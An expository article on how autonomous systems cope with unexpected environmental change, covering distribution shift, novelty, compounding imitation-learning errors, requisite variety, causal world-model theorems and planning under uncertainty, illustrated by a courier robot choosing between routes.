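# Robustness of Autonomous Systems to Unexpected Environmental Change

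## Background: an assigned objective in a changing environment

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision. A person assigns it an objective, and the system chooses the steps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists road vehicles, delivery robots, underwater vehicles and aircraft autopilots among its examples. The system's success depends on the assumptions behind the steps it chooses, such as that a road is open or that the brakes grip. When such an assumption stops holding, a system that did well in every test can stall or cause harm, even though its objective is the same as before.

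### Objective, environment and strategy

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. Its *objective* is to get each parcel to the right room by noon without hitting anybody or blocking a fire exit. The prohibitions are part of the objective, so a robot that delivers everything on time by shoving people aside has failed. Its *environment* is everything outside the robot that affects the result of its actions, including the lifts, the doors, the people in the corridors and the grip of the floor. Its *observations* are the data from its sensors, such as camera images and distances to the nearest wall. Its *actions* include driving forward, turning and calling the lift. Its *strategy*, or *policy* in the technical literature, is the rule or plan it uses to choose actions based on its observations, such as taking the east lift, turning left and following the wall to the room number.

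The boundary between a system and its environment is partly a convention. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for testing learning agents in small grid worlds, treats everything except the agent's decision-making as part of the environment, including the agent's body and sensors. Under this convention, a worn wheel and a blocked corridor are both environmental changes. This makes sense because in both cases an action that used to have one result now has another.

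Researchers usually write such a problem down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the form that Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, use, it has four parts, (S, A, P, R):

- S is the set of states, meaning all the situations that the robot and the building can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the system takes action a in state s. These transition probabilities are the *dynamics* of the environment.
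- R(s, a) is the reward, a number that scores taking action a in state s. The objective enters the mathematics here.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A strategy π assigns an action to each state, and the best strategy maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), the discounted sum of rewards over time t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, gives an example: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route is better.

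Real robots seldom have access to the full state. In a *partially observable* MDP, the system receives only an observation that gives partial information about the state. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a picture of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. The system therefore has to infer both its state and any change in the dynamics from past observations and actions.

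The best strategy depends on P as well as on R. If someone closes the east lift, P changes but R stays the same, and the strategy that was best last week may now be a poor one. *Regret* measures how much worse a strategy does than the best strategy for the same conditions.

### How conditions shift

Learning methods find patterns in training data and apply them to new cases. Paudel (2022) explains in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* that this assumes the training data and the new cases come from the same probability distribution. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in training or testing and those in use. Robots that learn in simulation face it as soon as they are deployed, because no simulator matches the world perfectly. Roboticists call this difference between simulation and the world the reality gap.

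The usual classification of shifts comes from prediction problems, where X stands for the input and Y for the right answer. The joint distribution splits in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which factor moves. Applied to the parcel robot:

- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The robot learned to recognise doors in daylight and now works through winter evenings, so the images are darker but a door is still a door.
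- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. After a theft, staff lock most of the doors they used to leave open. A locked door looks as it always did, and there are many more of them.
- *Concept shift*, or concept drift: P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same. The building manager reprograms the card readers so that a green light, which meant "unlocked", now means "alarm on".

The remedies for these shifts differ. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) describes covariate shift as a shortage of training examples, which more data can fix if it can be collected. More of the old data doesn't help with concept shift, because the relationship between inputs and outputs in that data no longer holds. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates concept shift as perhaps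 the hardest of the three to adapt to, since P(Y | X) is what a predictive model estimates.

This scheme does not neatly fit a system that acts. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so the data contain no correct answers Y. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore divide changes by the part of the Markov decision process (MDP) they affect. Some changes alter only the observations, such as a smudge on a camera lens, which distorts every image without changing the room. Others alter the dynamics, which are the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). In Hodge and colleagues' example of a car, driving at night changes the observations, and a different tyre friction changes the dynamics.

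An environment's dynamics can change while observations still look familiar. Taschin and colleagues study a learned controller that sets traffic signals according to the number of vehicles in each lane. After a big concert, the queues at a junction may look exactly like queues from training, but traffic over the next few minutes develops differently than it ever did in training. The controller's learned estimates of each action's value are then out of date, and a check on the inputs alone would not detect the change.

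Shifts also differ in pace. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes four patterns. In a sudden shift, the old conditions end at a precise moment. In a gradual shift, the new pattern appears more and more often until it predominates. An incremental shift passes through intermediate stages without a clear boundary, and in a recurrent shift, earlier conditions return after a while. The parcel robot might meet all four in a year: a lift breaks down, new tenants move in floor by floor, the floor polish wears off, and the tree in the lobby returns every December. Slow change allows more time to respond, but it may never produce a single observation that stands out.

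A sudden change can also be hard to detect. In SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, testers had agents play a board game repeatedly and changed the game's world without warning at the tenth game. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes some of these changes as obvious and others as statistically subtle, such as a die that becomes heavily biased. Agents had to signal when they were confident that something had changed and continue to play well.

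Hodge and colleagues list cyber-attacks, faults and evolving user needs among the reasons a system's behaviour changes over its lifetime. Attacks differ from the other two because an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage and can switch to another once the defender has blocked the first. Defending against attacks is a separate field. Weather, wear, roadworks and software updates can also do a lot of harm without anyone intending it.

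### Why the same change disrupts one agent and not another

If the office building gets new lamps, a new receptionist and a new floor plan, how much these changes matter depends on the robot. In *NovelGym*, a simulator for agents in altered grid worlds, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) define an aspect of the world as novel to an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. A novel aspect may still be irrelevant to the agent's task. The height of a lamp, for example, is new to a robot vacuum cleaner but does not affect its cleaning.

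Their clearest case is a flipped layout. An agent that navigates by a fixed map, turning left because the door was always on the left, meets a novelty when the simulator mirrors the rooms. In the same mirrored rooms, an agent that steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to surrounding objects, may carry on as before because its strategy didn't depend on which side the door was on.

Other definitions of novelty also depend on the agent's assumptions. According to *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, SAIL-ON counted anything as novel if it violated an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the world. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tests software agents, defines *environmental novelty* more exactly, as a change that keeps the objective fixed but breaks an assumption behind a strategy that had worked.

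Some researchers prefer to define novelty by the environment alone. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) argues for this definition because, if novelty depended on each agent's experience, two agents could be compared on the "same" novelty only if their histories matched. Ranking agents does require putting them all through the same change. But that change may not be equally serious for each of them, and a person who has delegated a task needs to know how it affects the particular system they are using. The two views are compatible in practice. Goel and colleagues first specify a transformation of the environment, then ask for which agents it is a novelty.

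*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020), by Boult and colleagues, begins with the related question of whether a noticeable change that doesn't affect performance counts as a novelty. Their framework distinguishes novelty in the world, in what the agent observes, and in the agent's own state. For example, a new corridor that the parcel robot never comes near is novel only in the world.

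An environmental change can make a task harder or easier, or change only how it is solved. In one *NovGrid* puzzle, an agent needs a key to get through a locked door to its goal. A "barrier" change makes the task longer, for instance by requiring two keys instead of one. A "delta" change leaves it equally long but different, with the blue key now opening the door instead of the yellow one. As Balloch (2024) notes in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, the agent has to experience the novelty to become aware of it. A "shortcut" change unlocks the door, and an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. It still reaches the goal, but its regret rises because a shorter route now exists.

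### Robustness, adaptability and reliability

*Robustness* means keeping acceptable performance when conditions change. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it, following an international standard, as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A system can meet this definition without changing what it does, as a thick wall does in a storm. *Adaptability* is the ability to revise the strategy after a change so that the same objective can still be reached, as when a driver finds a bridge closed and takes the next one.

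Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, similarly distinguishes systems that absorb a greater range of disruption from systems with the adaptive capacity to keep functioning when challenged. A presentation from the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, ties robustness to disruptions that designers have modelled well. Robustness is limited in this way because designers must choose in advance how much disruption a system should withstand, based on an estimate of what it will face.

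*Reliability* means meeting the objective consistently, within its limits, over the conditions that occur in use. The wall may withstand any flood and still be an unreliable defence if the river can go round it. The driver may find a way past every closure and still be unreliable because he arrives late one morning in five. A flimsy fence in a sheltered valley can be reliable, since the wind that would flatten it never blows there. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering and treats robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability. The others are consistency over repeated runs, the ability to recognise a likely failure, and the severity of the consequences when one happens. On this account, a more capable system is not necessarily more reliable, so testers have to measure reliability separately.

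### From expert systems to open-world learning

The problem is older than today's learning systems. Expert systems, the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s, ran on hand-written rules and were brittle in situations those rules didn't cover. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) argues that hand-built knowledge bases and systems that learn from large training sets have both succeeded on certain classes of problems, but that neither can deal with situations where its expertise is incomplete or wrong.

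*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists distributional shift as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and groups the five by cause. Two arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective, and one because the right objective takes too many resources to check often. The other two, unsafe exploration and distributional shift, can occur even when the formal objective is correct, so a well-stated objective does not protect a system against a changed environment. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. Harsh materials that worked well on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office, and if the office contains pets, which the robot has never encountered, it might try to wash them with soap.

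Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in unfamiliar conditions to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings give wrong transcriptions of noisy speech with high confidence. They also warned that proposed remedies often assume that only the inputs have changed and that P(Y | X), the probability of each output given the input, has not. Nobody can test this assumption in use because the correct outputs are unavailable, so a system that relies on it can fail silently.

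*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests the problem in a small grid. An agent learns to reach a goal by crossing a lava lake on a bridge. It trains on only one layout, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Standard algorithms maximise expected reward without regard to risk, so even an optimal strategy can be brittle under a change this small.

Langley, drawing on DARPA's plans for SAIL-ON, then turned the general worry into a problem statement, which appeared at a 2020 conference. It has three givens:

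- an agent architecture that uses expertise to operate in a range of environments;
- expertise that supports acceptable performance in that range;
- limited experience with an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes degrade performance.

The task is to find when the environment changed and what revised expertise the agent needs to perform acceptably. The original expertise may have come from programmers or from training. The agent must revise it from limited experience, which is demanding. Reinforcement learning can need millions of repeated runs, which Langley considers impractical for physical machines without a simulator, and relearning everything after each change would be too slow. He also assumes that the new conditions last for some time, so a new prevailing current is worth learning about, while a single gust of wind needs only a momentary correction.

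Langley's example is an unmanned underwater vehicle, built for coastal work near the surface, that enters a region with strong currents, distorted sonar and kelp that can foul its propellers. Four components have to work together. A performance element pursues the mission using its existing expertise. A monitoring element compares observations with expectations and might detect, for instance, that the vehicle keeps veering to the right. A diagnostic element evaluates possible causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and a repair element revises the part of the expertise at fault. Langley argued that researchers had studied each of these abilities in isolation but had not combined them in one system. The combination matters because a cross current requires a controller that allows for currents, whereas a misaligned propeller requires a new model of the propeller. If the vehicle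 misdiagnoses the cause, it will change expertise that was correct and continue to veer.

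## Why a fixed strategy fails and what adapting requires

Langley wanted to combine monitoring, diagnosis and repair. All three take time and computing power, and sometimes a simple fixed strategy does just as well without them. A delivery with one possible obstacle shows when a fixed strategy is good enough and when it fails.

### A courier and a bridge

A courier robot must deliver a parcel within 30 minutes. The short route crosses a bridge and takes 20 minutes, but the delivery fails if the bridge is closed. The long route always takes 28 minutes. Before setting off, the robot can spend 1 minute looking at a traffic camera on the bridge. Let q be the probability that the bridge is closed, and suppose q = 0.1.

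| Strategy | Deliveries on time | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route | 90% | 20 minutes when it succeeds |
| Always take the long route | 100% | 28 minutes |
| Check, then choose | 100% | 21.8 minutes |

The average in the last row is 1 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 28. On a day with a closure, the robot needs 29 minutes, which is still within the limit.

The robot that checks the bridge also has a fixed strategy in one sense, because it follows the same rule every day. But that rule chooses a route based on the state of the bridge, so the route changes when the bridge closes. The other two rules commit the robot to a route before it knows whether the bridge is open.

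For any q, checking first takes an average of 1 + 20(1 − q) + 28q = 21 + 8q minutes, which is less than 28 when q is below 0.875. Above that, the bridge is closed so often that the robot does better to take the long route without checking. At q = 0.1, a robot given the state of the bridge in advance would average 20.8 minutes. The regret of checking is therefore 1 minute, the time the check takes, and the regret of always taking the long route is 7.2 minutes.

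If closures are rare, whether checking is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure is. If a failed delivery counts as a loss of L minutes, checking beats the short route when L is greater than 28 + 1/q. With q = 0.1 the threshold is 38 minutes, but with q = 0.001 it is 1,028, because the robot makes a thousand checks for every closure it avoids. Preventing a late blood sample might justify that many checks, but preventing a late sandwich probably doesn't.

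If engineers start a long repair and q rises to 0.95, the short route succeeds one time in twenty. Checking first still delivers every parcel on time, but it takes 28.6 minutes on average, slightly longer than the long route. The strategy is therefore robust to this change, though it isn't the best response to it. A robot that checks first will also miss deliveries if the strategy's assumptions fail, for example if the camera freezes on an old picture or roadworks stretch the long route to 35 minutes.

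The robot must also learn of the closure early enough to act on it. Suppose it skips the camera and discovers the closure on arrival, 8 minutes from the depot. Going back and taking the long route brings the total to 8 + 8 + 28 = 44 minutes. Turning back would get the robot there in time only if the bridge were at most 1 minute from the depot. Otherwise, it needs a detour from the bridge that takes no more than 22 minutes.

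### How one mistake leads to others

The courier makes one choice per trip, but most autonomous systems make hundreds or thousands in a row. Each action affects what the system observes next, so the system's own mistakes can cause a distribution shift even if nothing else in the environment has changed.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how one mistake can lead to more in systems that learn by copying an expert. In behaviour cloning, the simplest version, the learner uses recordings of the expert to learn to predict what the expert did in each state. Suppose a robot learns to follow a pavement from recordings of a skilled driver. The driver never drifted towards the kerb, so the recordings contain no example of steering back from it. Once the robot drifts a little, it is in a state it knows less about and is more likely to make another mistake.

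Suppose a robot that has made no errors so far has a 1% chance of making one at each step, and that after its first error every later step is wrong too. The probability that step t is wrong is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which gives an expected 37 wrong steps out of 100. If the robot instead recovered fully before the next step each time, the expected number would be only 1. The chance of making at least one error is 63% in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the robot recovers.

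The general bound uses three quantities. T is the number of steps. ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert visits. J is the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it, the learner's policy π and the expert's policy π\* satisfy

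J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

The bound has two factors of T because an error can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps that follow. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the number of extra errors does grow with the square of T. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 extra errors, which is uninformative because 100 steps can't contain more than that. It is more informative for small error rates. With a 0.1% chance of a first error at each step and no recovery, the calculation above gives about 4.9 wrong steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the task length nearly quadruples the errors.

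The bound depends on how well the expert could recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that a learner with error rate ε *in the states it reaches itself* has a cost of at most J(π\*) + uTε. If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a wrong action sends the robot into the river, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with T².

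So recovery removes the problem only if the environment allows it and the system has learned what to do after its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, addresses the second condition. The learner runs its current policy, the expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

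Later work reaches different conclusions about whether regret must grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) finds that behaviour cloning can achieve linear growth if it trains on the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. This result applies when the expert always does the same thing in the same state and the learner uses one policy throughout. The two findings are compatible because quadratic growth remains when the learner needs a separate policy for every time step and nothing it learns about one step helps with another. In the 2024 paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, regret did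 not grow with task length once the rewards were adjusted for length.

Imitation errors can be worse in physical movement, where a robot arm chooses from a continuous range of forces and can't match an expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some seemingly benign settings, the learner's error when it acts on its own can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes this as proof that a better learning procedure alone cannot solve the problem, so it studies changes to what the learner does and sees, such as committing to several actions at a time.

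Errors also compound in software agents. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers gave language models the plan and all the knowledge a task required, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still fell as the task got longer, partly because earlier errors in a model's own output made new ones more likely. Assuming a constant 1% error rate per step would therefore be too optimistic for such a system.

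How well agents recover seems to depend on whether they get a signal that they have failed. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), every agent setup that began to starve eventually found food, and every builder whose site the game rejected eventually found a valid one, though often after much trial and error. Without error messages to prompt them, the same agents struggled to prepare several stages ahead and forgot details they had read earlier. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes recovery easier by saving matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its environment. After a failure, the agent returns to an earlier state with information about what it has already tried, which improved task success over the methods compared. In the terms of the bound, rewinding keeps u small. It works for files and databases that the agent's operators control, but it can't undo physical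 events such as dropping a parcel.

### Enough responses to choose from

To recover from a disturbance, a system needs an action that counteracts it. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, turned this into a general law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His *law of requisite variety* concerns a regulator that tries to keep some outcome steady against disturbances. "Variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities. Suppose that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

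number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Ashby's phrase "only variety can destroy variety" means that a controller with too few responses cannot cancel every disturbance. For example, wind might push a drone sideways by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 metres, while its controller can only do nothing or push back by 3 metres. Six disturbances divided by two responses gives three, so the drone will end up in at least three different positions across the six cases, whichever response the controller chooses in each. To hold the drone in a single position, the controller needs six different corrections.

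The law sets a minimum range of responses only when its condition holds, and the courier's case does not meet that condition. The long route gets the parcel there on time whether the bridge is open or closed, so one response is enough for both disturbances.

The law also doesn't require a system to learn or revise anything, since a lookup table with six corrections would satisfy it. Nor does it explain how the regulator finds out which disturbance has occurred. A drone with all six corrections but no wind sensor would still drift. Having enough responses is therefore necessary for success but not sufficient.

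Ashby and Roger Conant went further in 1970 with the good regulator theorem, which establishes that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. People often quote it as showing that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem is weaker than this, because the function may be trivial. For example, "take the long route whatever the state of the bridge" is such a function, and it contains no information about the bridge.

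### What low regret under many shifts implies

Richens and Everitt set out to prove a stronger version. They conclude that any agent that does well under a large set of distribution shifts, however it was built or trained, must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

A causal model here is a *causal Bayesian network*, which consists of a graph with arrows from causes to their direct effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. An arrow from "river level" to "bridge closed" means that raising the river would change the chance of a closure, but closing the bridge wouldn't change the river level. A table of correlations doesn't show this difference, because the correlation between high rivers and closed bridges is the same in both directions.

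The shifts in the theorem are *local interventions*. A local intervention, written do(V = f(v)), changes the value of one variable by a rule that depends on no other variable. Examples include closing the bridge regardless of the river, where f is a constant, adding two minutes to every wait at a traffic light, and swapping "open" and "closed". "Close the bridge if the river is high" is not local, because its rule depends on a second variable. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, which apply one intervention with some probability and another otherwise.

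They make two main assumptions:

- *The decision is unmediated.* The agent's decision affects how well it scores, but does not change anything in the environment that affects the score. A weather forecaster's decision is like this, since the forecast doesn't alter the weather.
- *The best strategy depends on the environment.* No single strategy is optimal for every possible distribution of the environment's variables. Without this assumption an agent could do well everywhere and know nothing.

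Under these assumptions, in almost all environments, the agent's optimal strategies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities upstream of its score. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of the score and never its average.

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition by working backwards from the score. To keep the score high under disturbances, the agent must account for how the score's direct causes affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on up the graph. The proof makes this precise by extracting the model from the agent's choices. In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan work through a small example whose numbers also fit the courier. The robot scores 1 if it takes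 the short route when the bridge is open or the long route when the bridge is closed, and 0 otherwise. The bridge is open with probability 0.7 when the river is low and 0.1 when it is high. A researcher knows the scoring rule and can watch the robot choose, but doesn't know these probabilities or whether the river matters.

1. The researcher holds the river low. The robot takes the short route, which reveals only that the bridge is more likely to be open than closed.
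2. The researcher now offers a lottery. With probability p the river stays low and the bridge behaves as usual, and with probability 1 − p someone closes the bridge. The robot knows p. The short route scores 0.7p on average and the long route 1 − 0.7p.
3. The researcher varies p and notes where the robot switches routes. An optimal robot switches where the two scores are equal, at p = 5/7. If x is the unknown probability of an open bridge, the switch comes at p = 1/(2x), so the researcher can work out that x = 0.7.
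4. The researcher repeats the procedure with the river held high. The robot now prefers the long route, so the lottery's alternative is a bridge that someone forces open. The switch comes at p = 5/9, which gives a 0.1 chance of an open bridge. Because 0.1 differs from 0.7, the river must affect the bridge.

With more variables, the full proof repeats these steps, starting with the direct causes of the score and working back through their causes. The researcher learns the river's effect on the bridge only from the robot's choices, without measuring it directly, so the robot's strategy must have contained that information.

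Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt relax the requirement to a regret of at most δ. The strategies then determine an approximate model, and for small δ the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ. In the example, a robot with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch routes anywhere the two score within 0.05 of each other, so the researcher's estimate of x could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.74. With a regret of up to 0.1, the range is 0.64 to 0.78, roughly twice as wide. The researcher could also miss weak causal links entirely. If the river changed the chance of an open bridge only from 0.70 to 0.68, the link would be undetectable at either level of regret.

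Conversely, an approximate causal model with a small error is enough to find strategies whose regret is proportional to that error. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't learn by experimenting on them, so to judge their risks well, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

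The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred, as the robot was told p. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unannounced change is harder and requires at least the same knowledge. That is right, but the theorem doesn't cover how a system in use would notice and identify a change, which was half the problem for Langley's underwater vehicle.

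The theorem also requires a very broad kind of robustness, to local interventions on every variable in the environment. The courier that checks the camera copes perfectly with one kind of change without needing to know why bridges close. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have learned part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't establish how much. The theorem also assumes unmediated decisions, which excludes most robots because their actions change their environment.

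### When actions change the environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this last restriction. The workshop version uses the example of an AI system that controls a garden sprinkler. The system gains points for wet grass and loses points for using water. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Turning on the sprinkler wets the grass, which raises the score, so the decision affects the score through the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, in this setting too, an agent that adapts optimally to shifts must have learned the causal model.

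The workshop version of the extension further assumes that the researcher already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else causes those variables, and with what probabilities. Its proof covers only optimal strategies, so it has no counterpart to the linear error result. Ceriscioli and Mohan extend it to tasks with many steps and to partially observable environments, where they also recover the transition probabilities.

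A related result replaces many shifts with many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of a sequence of up to n sub-goals. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, for every such goal. Its strategy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

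|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition has probability 0.9 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, goals with 21 sub-goals are enough to estimate that probability to within 0.1, and goals with 2,001 sub-goals are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. The proof again relies on giving the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals. The agent's choice reveals which one it is more likely to achieve.

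This theorem covers agents whose actions change the environment, but it assumes that the agent observes the environment fully and that the transition probabilities never change. So it shows only what a versatile agent knows about the world before a change. It doesn't apply to a courier with a single objective. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that plans only for the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any world model. They also note that an imperfect agent may know nothing about very unlikely transitions, since errors about them hardly affect its success rate. This gap is serious because a rare event can become common after a change, as the bridge closure does when q rises from 0.001 to 0.95.

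A causal model might still make relearning faster. If the model represents each mechanism in the environment separately, a change to one mechanism should require updating only one part of the model. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, using the simplest case, a cause X and an effect Y that each take K values. They compared a model that stores the probabilities of X, and of Y given X, with a reversed model that stores the probabilities of Y, and of X given Y. Both models fit the original data perfectly.

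When the distribution of the cause, X, changed, the causal model had to update only K numbers, while the reversed model had to update K² + K. The experiments used K = 20, so the counts were 20 and 420. The causal model adapted faster, as expected. When the effect, Y, changed so that it no longer depended on X, the reversed model was often faster, because the causal model had to update its probabilities for Y separately for every value of X. Averaged over both kinds of change, the causal model still adapted faster in the main version of the experiment. So a correct causal model usually helps a system adapt, but it is not always the fastest to update.

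### Acting to find out

All the theorems above concern what an agent knows about its environment. An agent trained on a limited number of conditions is bound to be unsure which conditions it now faces, and this uncertainty affects which strategy is best.

Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, explains the consequence for reinforcement learning (RL). Suppose an agent can observe the full state of its environment, so that the problem looks like an ordinary MDP. Its training data still fit many possible environments, which may differ in places it has never visited. In effect, the identity of the true environment is a hidden variable, and the fully observed problem has become a partially observable one. Ghosh and his colleagues call it an *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" marks uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge and not from chance. The agent should maximise

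Σ P(M | D) J_M(π),

where M is a possible environment, D is the training data, and J_M(π) is now the expected reward of strategy π in environment M.

The strategy that maximises this average may not be the best one for any single environment in the sum, as the courier example shows. If the state of the bridge is known, the robot's best strategy is to take the short route when the bridge is open and the long route when it is closed. Looking at the camera would take a minute and add no information. If the state of the bridge is unknown, looking first is the best strategy for a wide range of q. An agent trained only in known environments would never be rewarded for looking, so it would have no reason to learn to look.

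Ordinary classifiers mostly avoid this problem. A program that labels photographs gives one answer per picture, so its best guess is good enough. A robot that finds a door locked can act again, using what it learned from the attempt. If past experience has made it certain that the east door opens, it may keep pushing that door. If it instead treats this as 90% likely, it will try the east door first and then go to the west one.

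*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) combines this approach with causal models. Its example is a delivery rover that learned its strategy in mild city weather and now works somewhere with different friction and visibility. An ordinary planner would detect at most that the rover is doing badly. In a *causal POMDP*, the planner represents each possible shift as an intervention σ on a particular part of the model, such as friction. It keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), the probability that the environment is in state s and that shift σ has occurred, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation.

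In the courier example, such an update can change what the robot should do. Suppose the robot starts with q = 0.1 and notices that no traffic is coming from the direction of the bridge. If a lack of traffic is 90% likely when the bridge is closed and 20% likely when it is open, the probability of a closure rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third. Checking the camera is still worthwhile at this point. Two more independent signs of the same strength would raise the probability to 0.69 and then to 0.91. Because 0.91 is above the threshold of 0.875, the robot should then take the long route without checking.

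Adding the unknown shift to the belief makes the planning problem larger, but standard planning methods for partially observable problems still apply. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of a belief is still the maximum of a set of linear functions, which is the property those methods rely on. However, the planner needs a list of possible shifts in advance, and it assigns no probability to a change that is not on the list.

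Some shifts on the list may also look the same. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, someone alters a fair coin so that it lands on heads three times in four. One possible alteration keeps every head and turns half the tails into heads. Another turns half the heads into tails and all the tails into heads. Both give a fair coin the same odds, so no number of tosses will tell them apart. The difference would appear with a coin that always landed on heads, which the first alteration would leave unchanged and the second would make fair. Similarly, two faults in a robot can look identical on its usual route, and the robot may have to try something unusual to distinguish them.

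### When adapting is unnecessary or impossible

Sometimes a fixed strategy has enough margin that none of this is needed. The courier's long route works whether or not the bridge is open, so if 28 minutes is acceptable, a camera would only add a part that can break. Training against the worst case, covered in the next section, is a way to find such strategies. A generous deadline can also make an advance check or forecast unnecessary, though the robot may still have to change its route. With 60 minutes instead of 30, it could drive 8 minutes to the bridge, find it closed, go back, take the long route and arrive after 44 minutes.

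But a margin only covers delays up to its size. The long route leaves 2 minutes to spare, so a robot that relies on it will be late if roadworks add 3 minutes. The 60-minute deadline leaves 16 minutes after a wasted trip to the bridge, which is enough for most roadworks but not for a flood that closes both routes. Whoever chooses the fixed strategy has to judge how large the changes will be, and an adaptive system is most useful when that is hard to judge.

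A system cannot adapt to a change that has no observable effect before it causes harm. Suppose the bridge is open but has a hidden crack and will collapse under the robot's weight. If the cracked bridge produces the same observations as a sound one until it collapses, the robot will behave the same way on both. More intelligence or a better causal model would not change this. Learning during operation can't prevent the first collapse either, because the collapse is the first evidence of the crack.

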